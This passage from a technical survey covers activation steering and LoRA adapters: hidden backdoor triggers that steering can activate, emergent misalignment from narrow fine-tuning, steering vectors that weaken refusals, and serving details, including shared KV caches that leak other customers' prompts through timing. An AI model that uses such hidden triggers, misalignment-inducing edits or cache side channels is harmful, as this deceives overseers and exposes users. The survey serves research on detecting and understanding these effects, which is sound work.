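Attention can make the effect of steering depend on whether a trigger is in the prompt. Suppose a head's keys are (1, 0) for ordinary tokens and (0, 3) for the trigger, and the last token's query is (1, 0). Ordinary tokens score 1 and the trigger scores 0. If steering changes the query to (1, 2), ordinary tokens still score 1, but the trigger scores 6. In a prompt with nine ordinary tokens, the trigger's share of the attention rises from 4% to 94%. In a prompt without the trigger, the attention weights stay the same.

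Wang and colleagues tested this by steering the model while restoring the last token's queries to their unsteered values. Restoring them in every layer stopped the trigger from working. They call this evidence preliminary. The vector and the adapter both failed the harder test, in which the model has to report that it has a backdoor, and scored below the original model.

The result means that someone inspecting an edited model cannot rule out a hidden trigger just because the edit adds the same vector to every prompt.

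### Different vectors with the same effect

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the functions task with different random seeds, the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. They might have been expected to match if training finds a concept that the model already represents. The learned vectors were also unlike the obvious candidate, the activation for the real concept minus the activation for its codename, although that vector worked well in early layers too.

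Two vectors can point in very different directions and still share the component that affects a behaviour. For example, if only the first number in each vector affects the behaviour, (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 4) have the same effect on it, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.05.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, showed that even this overlap is unnecessary. They trained one vector per layer on a science task, then trained further sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Later sets generally did worse, and the decline was steeper in smaller models.

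Even when a trained adapter is close to one direction, other directions may have the same effect. But training doesn't always produce different directions. When Cai and colleagues extracted vectors from models trained in different ways on the same task, the first vector was similar across models, and so was the second.

### How much reasoning fits in a fixed vector

Ward and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter that produced most of the reasoning improvement of full fine-tuning. The table gives the scores for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct.

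| Test | Base | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lowest figure depends on a difference of three problems between the adapter and full fine-tuning.

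Each of the rank-1 adapter's 448 gates has its own direction, so "rank 1" does not mean one direction for the whole model. The gates also appear to serve varied functions. Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the gates' values and obtained about 2,000 features. A language model classified 62% of these features as having one clear meaning, compared with 22% of the individual gates. Examples include features for mathematical operators, hesitation words like "Hmm", and part of the formula for the volume of a sphere.

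Cai and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, then trained fixed vectors to make the original models imitate the trained ones. One vector per layer recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* interprets a similar result as a sign that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has.

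The two findings are compatible. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, fixed vectors did much worse, and sometimes failed completely, when the model being imitated had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The more the imitated model's outputs differed from the original model's, the more full fine-tuning outperformed LoRA, and the more LoRA outperformed fixed vectors. Ward and colleagues trained on reasoning written by a different model, DeepSeek R1, and learning to imitate it probably required more changes that depend on the input.

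Fixed vectors also worked poorly near the end of the network. Cai and colleagues improved the results at all four late layers they tested by letting the strength of a single direction vary by token. A constant strength with the same number of parameters did not help. They argue that an early vector passes through many nonlinear layers, which give it different effects in different contexts, while a late vector passes through few. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the vector at the last layer mostly made the answer more likely to begin with words such as "To" or "Step".

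### Why narrow training favours one direction

The training data partly explains this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. The researchers ran each model and its base on random web text and averaged the difference in activations at the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the training data, the average difference revealed what that data was about. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it with its average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

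An automated investigator based on GPT-5 was more than twice as good at identifying the purpose of the training when given these differences. Removing the constant shift made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, which suggests they had overfitted to something all the training examples share. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well. An adapter trained on a large, varied dataset may therefore look much less like a steering vector than the adapters researchers usually study.

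The low rank of the adapter matters too. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how one model can pick up another's preferences from apparently meaningless data. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, a "student" copy of the same model also preferred cats.

The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector. Blank and colleagues found that a rank-8 adapter trained on the numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model's activations raised that model's preference for the target. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the effect.

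Steering also helped predict which preferences would spread. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B. For four of them, including raccoons and giraffes, the teacher's vector could not produce the preference, and students did not learn it from the numbers either.

Under full fine-tuning, students learned the teacher's vector less reliably, and the preferences did not transfer. Using a low-rank adapter thus seems to make a student more likely to learn the vector. The optimiser also mattered. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates, and the student failed to learn the vector. Adam avoided this by scaling each parameter's updates separately.

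### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the most worrying case of a narrow dataset having broad effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to do dangerous sports.

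In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues made the problem small enough to inspect by training just nine rank-1 adapters on bad medical advice, one in each of nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions about 11% of the time. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

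The researchers computed a direction for each layer by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Ablating each layer's own direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0%, and ablating one layer's direction throughout the model reduced it to 1%. They also ablated this direction, which came from a model trained on medicine, in a different fine-tune of the same base model. That fine-tune had 336 adapters of rank 32 and was trained on dangerous sports advice. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%.

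Adding a misalignment direction can also make the original chat model misaligned. With a direction from a larger medical fine-tune, up to 50% of the chat model's answers were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tune itself.

A single rank-1 adapter can also cause emergent misalignment. Its output direction, b, acts like a steering vector whose strength varies by token, but b had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude, so the overlap is very small, though roughly three times the typical chance value.

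The researchers found some support for two explanations. The first is that b and the misalignment direction share a small part that matters and differ in everything else, as in the three-number example above. Ablating the misalignment direction from b alone reduced misalignment by 30%, while ablating it from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. The overlap therefore matters more than its size suggests, but it cannot fully explain the misalignment.

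The second explanation is that later layers turn the two vectors into similar changes. When each vector was used separately to steer the model, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Comparing vectors only at the layer where they are applied can therefore miss much of their similarity.

The nine adapters learned something specific to medicine as well as general misalignment. According to Soligo and colleagues, six contribute to the general behaviour and two specialise in misaligned medical answers. The researchers identified these roles by predicting an answer's type from the adapters' gates, then checked them by steering with subsets of the adapters. The predictions were at most 69% accurate before the researchers restricted them to the most relevant tokens.

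### Why training finds the general solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by giving bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models usually become misaligned more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Experts they surveyed beforehand had failed to predict it.

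The narrow solution does exist. Soligo and colleagues obtained it by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training then has to balance two goals:

loss = how improbable the model finds the bad advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The narrow solution also corresponds to a direction in activation space, so the researchers could compare it with the general one.

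The general solution achieved a lower loss on the training data and was less sensitive to small random changes. It also had more effect on the model's predictions for text resembling its original training data. These advantages may explain why ordinary training tends to produce it. The model already represents a general tendency towards harmful advice well, and strengthening that tendency makes every training example more probable. Restricting the harm to medicine requires an extra condition, and nothing in the training data favours learning one unless a penalty is added.

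Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to avoid emergent misalignment by varying how the learning rate changed during training. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, no schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly better behaved elsewhere. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' account, but it covers only one model and one dataset. Unlike the KL penalty, a different schedule leaves the training objective unchanged and affects only the path that training takes.

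### Where the shared direction breaks down

The datasets that gave such similar directions also share a format, in which a person asks for advice and a model answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment directions from a wider range of datasets, including unpopular aesthetic preferences and versions of the advice rewritten as computer code.

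| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

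Vectors with a similarity of 0.04 can have related effects, so low similarity alone does not show that two misalignment directions work differently. But Li and colleagues also took the misalignment direction from Olmo trained on insecure code and ablated it in Olmo trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose significantly, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. Removing the same "misalignment direction" from every fine-tuned model could therefore make some of them more misaligned.

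Li and colleagues argue that the harm spreads more to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured the distance, in the base model's activations, between each test prompt and the average training prompt. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, and both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would be for individual prompts. But the relationship did hold across many layers. Prompts that asked a model to play an evil character showed no such pattern, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply moves the model along a persona vector for evil.

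In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found that adapters trained on different subjects made a model misaligned partly through the same attention heads. They trained three rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the heads by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers reduced them much less.

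This supports a shared mechanism, but the final test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets were in the advice format. It is still unknown whether a model trained on insecure code uses the same heads.

Even when a direction can cause misalignment, removing it may not undo the training. In simplified artificial tasks, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that pushing a model along one direction easily made it misaligned, but pushing a misaligned model the opposite way only partly repaired it. A single score can also make models look more alike than they are. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in very different ways.

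### Adding a fine-tune's average shift to the base model

If an adapter's effect is close to a fixed vector, adding that vector to the original model's activations should reproduce the harm without the adapter. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, mainly on Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code with LoRA, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then steered the original model with these averages at a strength of 3.

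The table gives the percentage of harmful requests, from two standard collections, that received an answer judged both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: base | StrongREJECT: fine-tuned | StrongREJECT: steered | HEx-PHI: base | HEx-PHI: fine-tuned | HEx-PHI: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 | 22 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0 | 13 | 20 | 0 | 26 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0 | 20 | 23 | 0 | 29 | 35 |
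| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 2 | 22 | 58 | 4 | 33 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 1 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 34 |

These tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues defined emergent misalignment by answers to open-ended questions, and noted that such models may still refuse direct requests for harm. The results are therefore clearer evidence of weakened refusals than of broad misalignment.

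A control experiment helps rule out that any vector added at that strength would have had the same effect. A vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code, added at the same strength and in the same layers, produced no harmful answers on either collection, and nearly every answer was coherent. But the secure-code model gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests in one collection and 15% in the other. The average shift therefore did not capture whatever had weakened that model's refusals.

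The control may also explain a disagreement with Korznikov and colleagues (2025). According to Cao and colleagues, Korznikov's team used random vectors and features from sparse autoencoders, which can weaken refusals, but found that their steering vectors' effects carried over to other domains only to a limited extent. Unlike a random vector, a vector extracted from a model fine-tuned on bad examples contains the change those examples produced, so the two results are compatible. However, no one seems to have tested both kinds of vector under identical conditions.

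Cao and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, but the strength they used makes this doubtful. A strength of 1 adds the average shift that fine-tuning produced, and a strength of 3 adds three times as much. On Qwen3.5-27B, they steered at four consecutive layers, and the additions accumulate because the residual stream is a running sum. If the shifts at neighbouring layers are similar and the layers do not cancel them, the total at strength 3 is roughly twelve times the original shift.

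On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers slightly less often than the base model, but steering with three times its average shift produced harmful answers to 20% of requests. Enlarging the shift may have caused some of that harm. It's unclear how much, because the comparison includes only a strength of 3 for this model.

Cao and colleagues varied the strength on Qwen3.5-27B, but over a wider and earlier range of layers than in the main comparison. At a strength of 1, only one of 313 requests received a harmful answer. The rate reached 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and 0% at 5. Only four answers at a strength of 5 were coherent enough to count, so the fall did not mean that the model had become safe again. No result at a strength of 1 is available for the layers used in the main comparison.

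For the 27B model, the difference on StrongREJECT is also small, with 73 harmful answers from steering and 62 from fine-tuning. Elsewhere the paper gives 105 for what appears to be the same steering setup, without explaining the discrepancy. The design favours fine-tuning in some ways, since the adapter acted on every token while steering stopped soon after the answer began. The experiment shows that an enlarged version of the average shift can do more harm than the fine-tuning it came from, but not whether steering is more dangerous at equal strength. A fairer test would enlarge the adapter's own change by the same factor, or steer with the average shift at its natural size.

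## Running steering and adapters in deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far ran one edited model at a time. A commercial service may have to handle requests for hundreds of adapters at once. Giving each adapter its own copy of the model would waste memory, since a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB and a small adapter for it about 8 MB. Servers therefore usually keep one copy of the base model on a GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic, and run the adapters alongside it without merging them into its weights.

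### A request's path through the server

In vLLM, a user chooses an adapter by writing its name, such as "sql-lora", where the model's name would normally go. If the service runs on several machines, a router can send the request to one that already has the adapter. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes this for its Dynamo serving software. Both programs can load more adapters without restarting. vLLM's documentation warns that this is risky in production, because users may gain some control over which adapters the server runs.

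The request then waits in a queue before going through two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores the prompt's keys and values in the KV cache. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at every step.

The server processes requests in batches, and re-forms the batch at each step so that new requests can join. Suppose a batch contains three tokens with activations h₁, h₂ and h₃. The first request uses adapter 1, the second uses adapter 2 and the third uses none. At each adapted layer, the server does the following:

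1. It multiplies all three activations by W in one operation, so it has to read W from memory only once.
2. It computes B₁A₁h₁ and B₂A₂h₂.
3. It adds these to the first two results and leaves the third alone.

Standard GPU code for multiplying a batch applies the same matrix to every row, so it can't do the second step efficiently. Punica, a system that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, introduced specialised code that handles different adapters in the same batch. vLLM's adapter code is based on it.

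Even so, the second step is slow for its size. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *PreFT*, explain why by counting how many operations the multiplication by A performs for each byte it reads or writes:

operations per byte = 1 / (1/r + 1/b + 1/d)

Here r is the rank, b is the number of tokens that share the adapter, and d is the length of the activation. An Nvidia H100 GPU needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. With r = 8 and d = 4096, the formula gives 6.4 operations per byte if 32 tokens share an adapter, and 0.9 if each token has its own. The GPU therefore spends most of this step waiting for memory. Prefill has less of this problem, because each read of an adapter serves many tokens in a long prompt.

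In a test on one H100, Llama 3.1 8B generated 3,606 tokens per second without adapters and roughly half that when each request used one of 32 adapters chosen at random. The adapters were rank 1, which is about as small as LoRA adapters get.

Adapters also compete for GPU memory with the base model's weights and the KV cache, as *InfiniLoRA* (2026) points out. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values of one token take about 131 KB, so an 8.4 MB adapter takes the space of 64 cached tokens and a 1.4 GB adapter of rank 256 takes the space of more than 10,000.

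*S-LoRA* (2023) made it possible to serve thousands of adapters from one machine. It keeps them in main memory, copies those in use to the GPU, and manages adapters and cached values in a single pool of memory. Copying takes time, so later systems try to overlap it with computation. During prefill, the input lengths are known, so the server can load the next adapter while it processes the current batch. Decoding is harder to plan because batches are larger and the length of each answer isn't known in advance.

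### Merging when there are many adapters

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that a single merged adapter adds no delay, which makes merging the better choice when every user wants the same adapter. With many adapters, the operator must either store a full set of weights for each or rewrite the weights at every switch. A batch can also contain only requests for the currently merged adapter. dLoRA, a system surveyed in *LoRazor* (2026), chooses between merged and unmerged operation while it runs.

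*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that in a working image-generation service that merges adapters on demand, 77.7% of requests used no adapter, 20.7% used one and 1.6% used several. Loading and merging the first adapter caused most of the extra delay, and each further adapter added less. The delay from merging on demand is easier to tolerate in this kind of service than in one where most requests need an adapter.

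### Switching an edit on or off mid-conversation

The KV cache saves work only if its stored entries match what the model would compute. When an operator switches on an adapter that changes the value matrix, the cache still holds W_V h for each earlier token, but the edited model would compute (W_V + BA)h. The mismatch arises even if the adapter doesn't change the key and value matrices, because a change to any layer's output also changes the inputs of the layers above it.

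Steering causes the same problem, but only in the layers above the hook. If a hook adds a vector after layer 20 of 32, only the cached keys and values in layers 21 to 32 become incorrect. In practice the server still has to run the whole conversation through the model again, because the cache doesn't contain the layer 20 activations needed to restart from layer 21.

An operator who keeps the old cache anyway gets a mixture of two models. To measure the effects of such mixtures, Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, trained rank-32 adapters for 12 tasks on each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They then had the base model answer using a cache that the fine-tuned model had computed, and vice versa.

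Habits the adapter had learned, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly came from the cache. The base model adopted them when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when given the base model's. Skills such as extracting data in JSON format or converting Hungarian spelling to sounds depended more on the weights in use while the model wrote the answer. Emergent misalignment followed the same pattern as habits. Qwen2.5-7B never gave misaligned answers before training on bad medical advice, and gave them 7.2% of the time afterwards. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time when all its cached keys and values, including those for the answer so far, came from the fine-tuned model.

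Switching on an adapter while keeping the old cache may give the model the adapter's skill without its style, and switching it off may leave the style in place. Some combinations of model and cache also produce broken output. On a task that involves parsing sentences, the fine-tuned models got stuck repeating text in 17 to 41% of answers when the base model had computed the entire cache.

A few positions accounted for much of the effect, particularly tokens in the system prompt, the markers between turns, and the last token of the prompt. These tokens are identical in every training example, which may be why training stores so much there. Loos and Eberle switched models at the start of an answer, not in the middle of a long conversation. They found that models trained with a higher learning rate, or with full fine-tuning, relied less on their own cache.

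### Activated LoRA and prompt-only adapters

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid the mismatch by training the adapter to work with the base model's cache. The adapter has no effect until a short sequence of invocation tokens appears. For keys, and likewise for queries and values, the layer computes

before the invocation: k = W_K h

from the invocation on: k = (W_K + BA)h

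Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so everything before the invocation is identical to what the base model computes. With 10,000 cached tokens and 20 new ones, an ordinary adapter has to process 10,020 tokens before it can start its answer, while an activated one processes 20. This suits brief checks in the middle of a longer task, such as whether the base model's last answer is faithful to a document. Several such adapters can use the same cache, and the base model can reuse the cache entries for prompt tokens that an adapter processed before its invocation, but not the entries the adapter added afterwards.

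*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) adds the method to vLLM, which divides the cache into blocks and labels each with a code computed from its tokens, the preceding block's code and the adapter's identity. The modified version leaves the adapter's identity out of the codes for blocks before the invocation, so that they match the base model's. With a 1,024-token prompt, 84% of the activated adapter's input was already in the cache, compared with none of a standard adapter's.

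The adapter's step then ran up to 58 times faster, but that was with prompts of about 65,000 tokens and answers of only 16. The prompts and adapters were random, so the test measured speed but not accuracy. Greenewald and colleagues found activated adapters competitive with standard ones in accuracy, though the activated ones sometimes needed a higher rank. An activated adapter has to use the keys and values that the base model stored for earlier tokens, whereas a standard adapter can change them to make useful information easier to find.

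PreFT applies the adapter only to the prompt and drops it during decoding, when adapters add the most overhead. With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, prompt-only LoRA processed 1.87 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA. Loos and Eberle's results suggest that prompt-only adapters should work well for habits and less well for skills.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues say that switching the adapter off partway through a request does not significantly reduce benchmark accuracy after supervised training. However, 9 of their 16 comparisons show a statistically significant difference, and 8 of those favour adapters that stay on throughout. The gaps were at most 3.4 percentage points, so switching the adapter off may still be worthwhile for a busy service. *LoRazor* describes a compromise that sets, for each request, how long the adapter stays active during decoding.

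### Caches shared between users

vLLM's labels keep different adapters' cached values apart on one machine. Large services often add a second cache that many machines share, and this is where isolation can fail. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, inspected three add-ons that connect vLLM to shared caches. All three looked up entries by their tokens and general details of the model, but not by adapter. A request for one adapter could therefore receive keys and values computed with another.

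To see what harm this does, Song and colleagues trained two adapters to classify reviews, one with normal labels and one with the labels swapped. When the second adapter received the first one's cache, its accuracy on 100 reviews fell from 94% to 64%, and the server reported no error. In another test, a cache that was wrong for only a quarter of the prompt lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%.

Merging does not solve this. Models with merged adapters lost about as much accuracy (94% to 60%), because the shared cache did not distinguish their weights either. Version 0.5.20 of SGLang, another widely used serving program, does include an adapter identifier, which kept the two adapters apart. But the identifier depended on the adapter's name and location, so when Song and colleagues replaced the file's contents without changing either, the server kept using the old adapter's cached values.

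Shared caches can also reveal what other customers have asked, because a prompt that is already in the cache gets a faster response. vLLM lets operators add a secret value, called a salt, to keep customers' entries separate on one machine, but the three add-ons did not apply it. An attacker who timed responses could then pick out another customer's prompt from 100 candidates with 93% accuracy. SGLang 0.5.20 did apply the salt.

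Song and colleagues propose adding the missing details to the label, including the adapter and the salt. Their list doesn't include steering vectors, which a server that steers only some requests would also need to add. Otherwise, users whose requests aren't steered could receive keys and values computed with steering.

### Fitting hooks into a fast engine

Ordinary hooks are written in Python, but fast servers avoid running Python while the model computes because starting each small GPU operation from the main processor takes time. Instead, they record the sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it. The replay uses fixed array sizes and memory addresses and does not involve the main processor (Blum, Silberstein and David, *OrigaMI*, 2026), so Python hooks do not run during it. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*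 (2026) avoids this problem by turning CUDA graphs off, which also removes their speed benefit.

Batching also makes steering harder, because vLLM joins the tokens of all current requests into one array. A hook that adds a vector to the whole array steers every user's request, so to steer only some of them, it has to identify which rows belong to which request. When a large model is split across several GPUs, the programmer also has to install the hook in each process, and the hook receives only part of some outputs. Attention scores are even harder to access, because the fast attention code never stores them.

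*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering system built on vLLM and shows how much of the lost speed careful engineering can recover. Its measurements used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with a vector added at every token position.

| Setting | Tokens per second, short answers | Change | Tokens per second, long answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10,248 | | 7,563 | |
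| One layer | 9,194 | −10% | 7,244 | −4% |
| All 28 layers | 8,991 | −12% | 7,074 | −6% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 8,307 | −19% | 6,854 | −9% |

Two older research tools, pyreft and repeng, generated only 653 and 317 tokens per second when steering all layers on long answers. Neither runs on vLLM, so much of the speed gap comes from the underlying inference engine. Because steering adds so little arithmetic, almost all of the slowdown in the table must come from the overhead around it. Steering 28 layers instead of one added only about two percentage points to the slowdown.

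vLLM itself still can't read or change a model's internal activations, according to Ko and colleagues, writing in November 2026. Their plug-in, vLLM Hook, now makes the steering step part of the CUDA graph by default. Each request can have its own vector, strength and layers. Programmers can still attach ordinary Python hooks, but only with the graphs turned off.

OrigaMI also builds its edits into the graph, including conditional ones such as CAST. For CAST, it tests the activation at layer 12 and writes the result to a fixed place in GPU memory. The steering step at layers 15 to 23 reads the result from there, so the main processor doesn't have to decide whether to steer. OrigaMI is a research prototype. In their own measurements, its developers, Blum and colleagues, report overheads up to a hundred times lower than those of existing tools and no measurable overhead for edits that are installed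 but switched off.

When every token of every request gets the same vector, the operator can store the vector as a bias and serve the model normally, without any of this machinery.

### Combining edits

Edits at a single layer add up. Two steering vectors contribute m₁v₁ + m₂v₂, and two adapters contribute (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h, the same as one adapter whose rank is the sum of theirs. The adapters have to be combined by adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, because multiplying (B₁ + B₂) by (A₁ + A₂) also produces the untrained cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁.

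The effects of combined edits on behaviour don't necessarily add up, because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs x − 3 when x is above 3, and 0 otherwise. If x starts at 0 and two vectors each raise it by 2, neither vector alone changes the neuron's output, but together they raise x to 4 and the output to 1. An edit at an earlier layer also changes the input to a later adapter's gates, so the adapter adds something different from what it added in training.

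Combined edits can also change the targeted traits as intended but damage other abilities, which testing only those traits would miss. When Perin and colleagues subtracted their three trait edits from Qwen 2.5 7B together, all three traits weakened, but the model's score on a maths test fell by nine points.

When several vectors apply at the same position, EasySteer lets users either add them together or use only the one with the highest priority. Its speed test with three vectors does not measure interference, because every vector was zero. Ostermann and colleagues write that cleanly combining several LoRA adapters is still difficult, that the evidence for doing so with steering is mixed, and that researchers rarely measure how well edits combine. For now, an operator who wants to use two edits at once has to test them together.

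### What operators have made public

Adapters are an established product feature. Apple's June 2024 account of its on-device model describes about 3 billion parameters, with separate adapters for tasks such as summarising text. The phone loads the adapter for the current task, keeps it in memory for a while and swaps it for another when needed. Greenewald and colleagues list OpenAI, Together AI and Predibase among the companies that sell LoRA fine-tuning. The vLLM and NVIDIA documentation describes adapter serving as a standard function.

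There is very little public evidence of steering in production. The clearest case from an operator is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, then fixed that feature at a high value, which made the model bring up the bridge in almost any conversation. It was a public demonstration of interpretability research, and Anthropic did not present it as a way to run a product.

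More recent production work uses probes, which read activations without changing them. Blum and colleagues cite probes that detect misuse in Google's Gemini, and tests at Anthropic of probes that examine production traffic and pass suspicious requests on for closer checks. Probes need access to the same internal states as steering, so some of the engineering for steering is already in place.

Companies may steer models without announcing it. A steering vector stored as a bias term needs no special software, and users who see only the model's answers would have no direct way to detect the steering.

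## How far each method shifts behaviour, and its cost in ability and reliability

An operator who wants a model to behave differently can usually write a prompt, add a steering vector or train an adapter. The choice depends partly on how far each method shifts the behaviour and how much it harms the model's ability and reliability.

It is hard to judge how far steering has shifted a model's behaviour from its finished answers, because strong steering can make the text incoherent. For example, a model steered towards positive restaurant reviews might repeat "food" and "wonderful" among stray symbols. A low score for that answer could mean that the steering failed to make the model positive, or that it made the model both positive and incoherent.

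### Measuring preference and utility separately

Xu and colleagues get around this by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers to the same prompt. One answer, A₊, expresses the target concept, and the other, A₋, expresses its opposite. They assume that each probability is a product of two parts:

P(A₊) = P(u) × P(+)

P(A₋) = P(u) × P(−)

P(u) is the probability that the model does the task properly. P(+) and P(−) are its preferences for each side, and they sum to 1. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(u), while adding them leaves only P(u). This gives two separate measures:

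preference log-odds = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility log-odds = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

The table works through one pair of restaurant reviews with invented probabilities.

| Steering | Positive review | Negative review | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 1.1 | −2.4 |
| Moderate | 7.6% | 0.4% | 2.9 | −2.4 |
| Strong | 0.99% | 0.01% | 4.6 | −4.6 |

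Moderate steering moves probability from the negative review to the positive one and leaves their combined probability at 8%, so utility stays the same. Strong steering raises the preference for the positive review further, but the combined probability falls to 1%, and the other 7 percentage points go to other texts.

This definition of utility is narrow because it treats every text except the two prepared answers as a failure, including good reviews in different words. A complete answer also has a tiny probability in practice, so Xu and colleagues offer the option of averaging the loss over tokens. The averaged values are no longer the probabilities of whole answers, and two of them can add up to more than 1, which leaves the utility formula undefined. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing different strengths of one edit than for judging how capable a model is.

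### How preference and utility change with strength

Xu and colleagues applied these measures to steering vectors, LoRA adapters and full changes to one weight matrix, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks were a multiple-choice test of psychopathic tendencies, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark.

For all three kinds of edit, preference changed roughly linearly at small strengths and then flattened out, as described in the first section. Utility was highest near a strength of zero, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, and then declined until it levelled off. In some cases, a weak edit in either direction raised utility slightly. A weak edit can therefore shift preference with almost no loss of utility, but strengthening it reduces utility further and shifts preference by smaller and smaller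 amounts.

Xu and colleagues explain the curves with an assumption about where activations normally lie. On inputs that the model handles well, they suppose, activations stay near a small region of activation space, which they call a manifold. Training has prepared the later layers only for activations from around this region. A large push takes an activation outside it, and the later layers then process it unreliably. A factor D(m), between 0 and 1, represents how well they can still process it:

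D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

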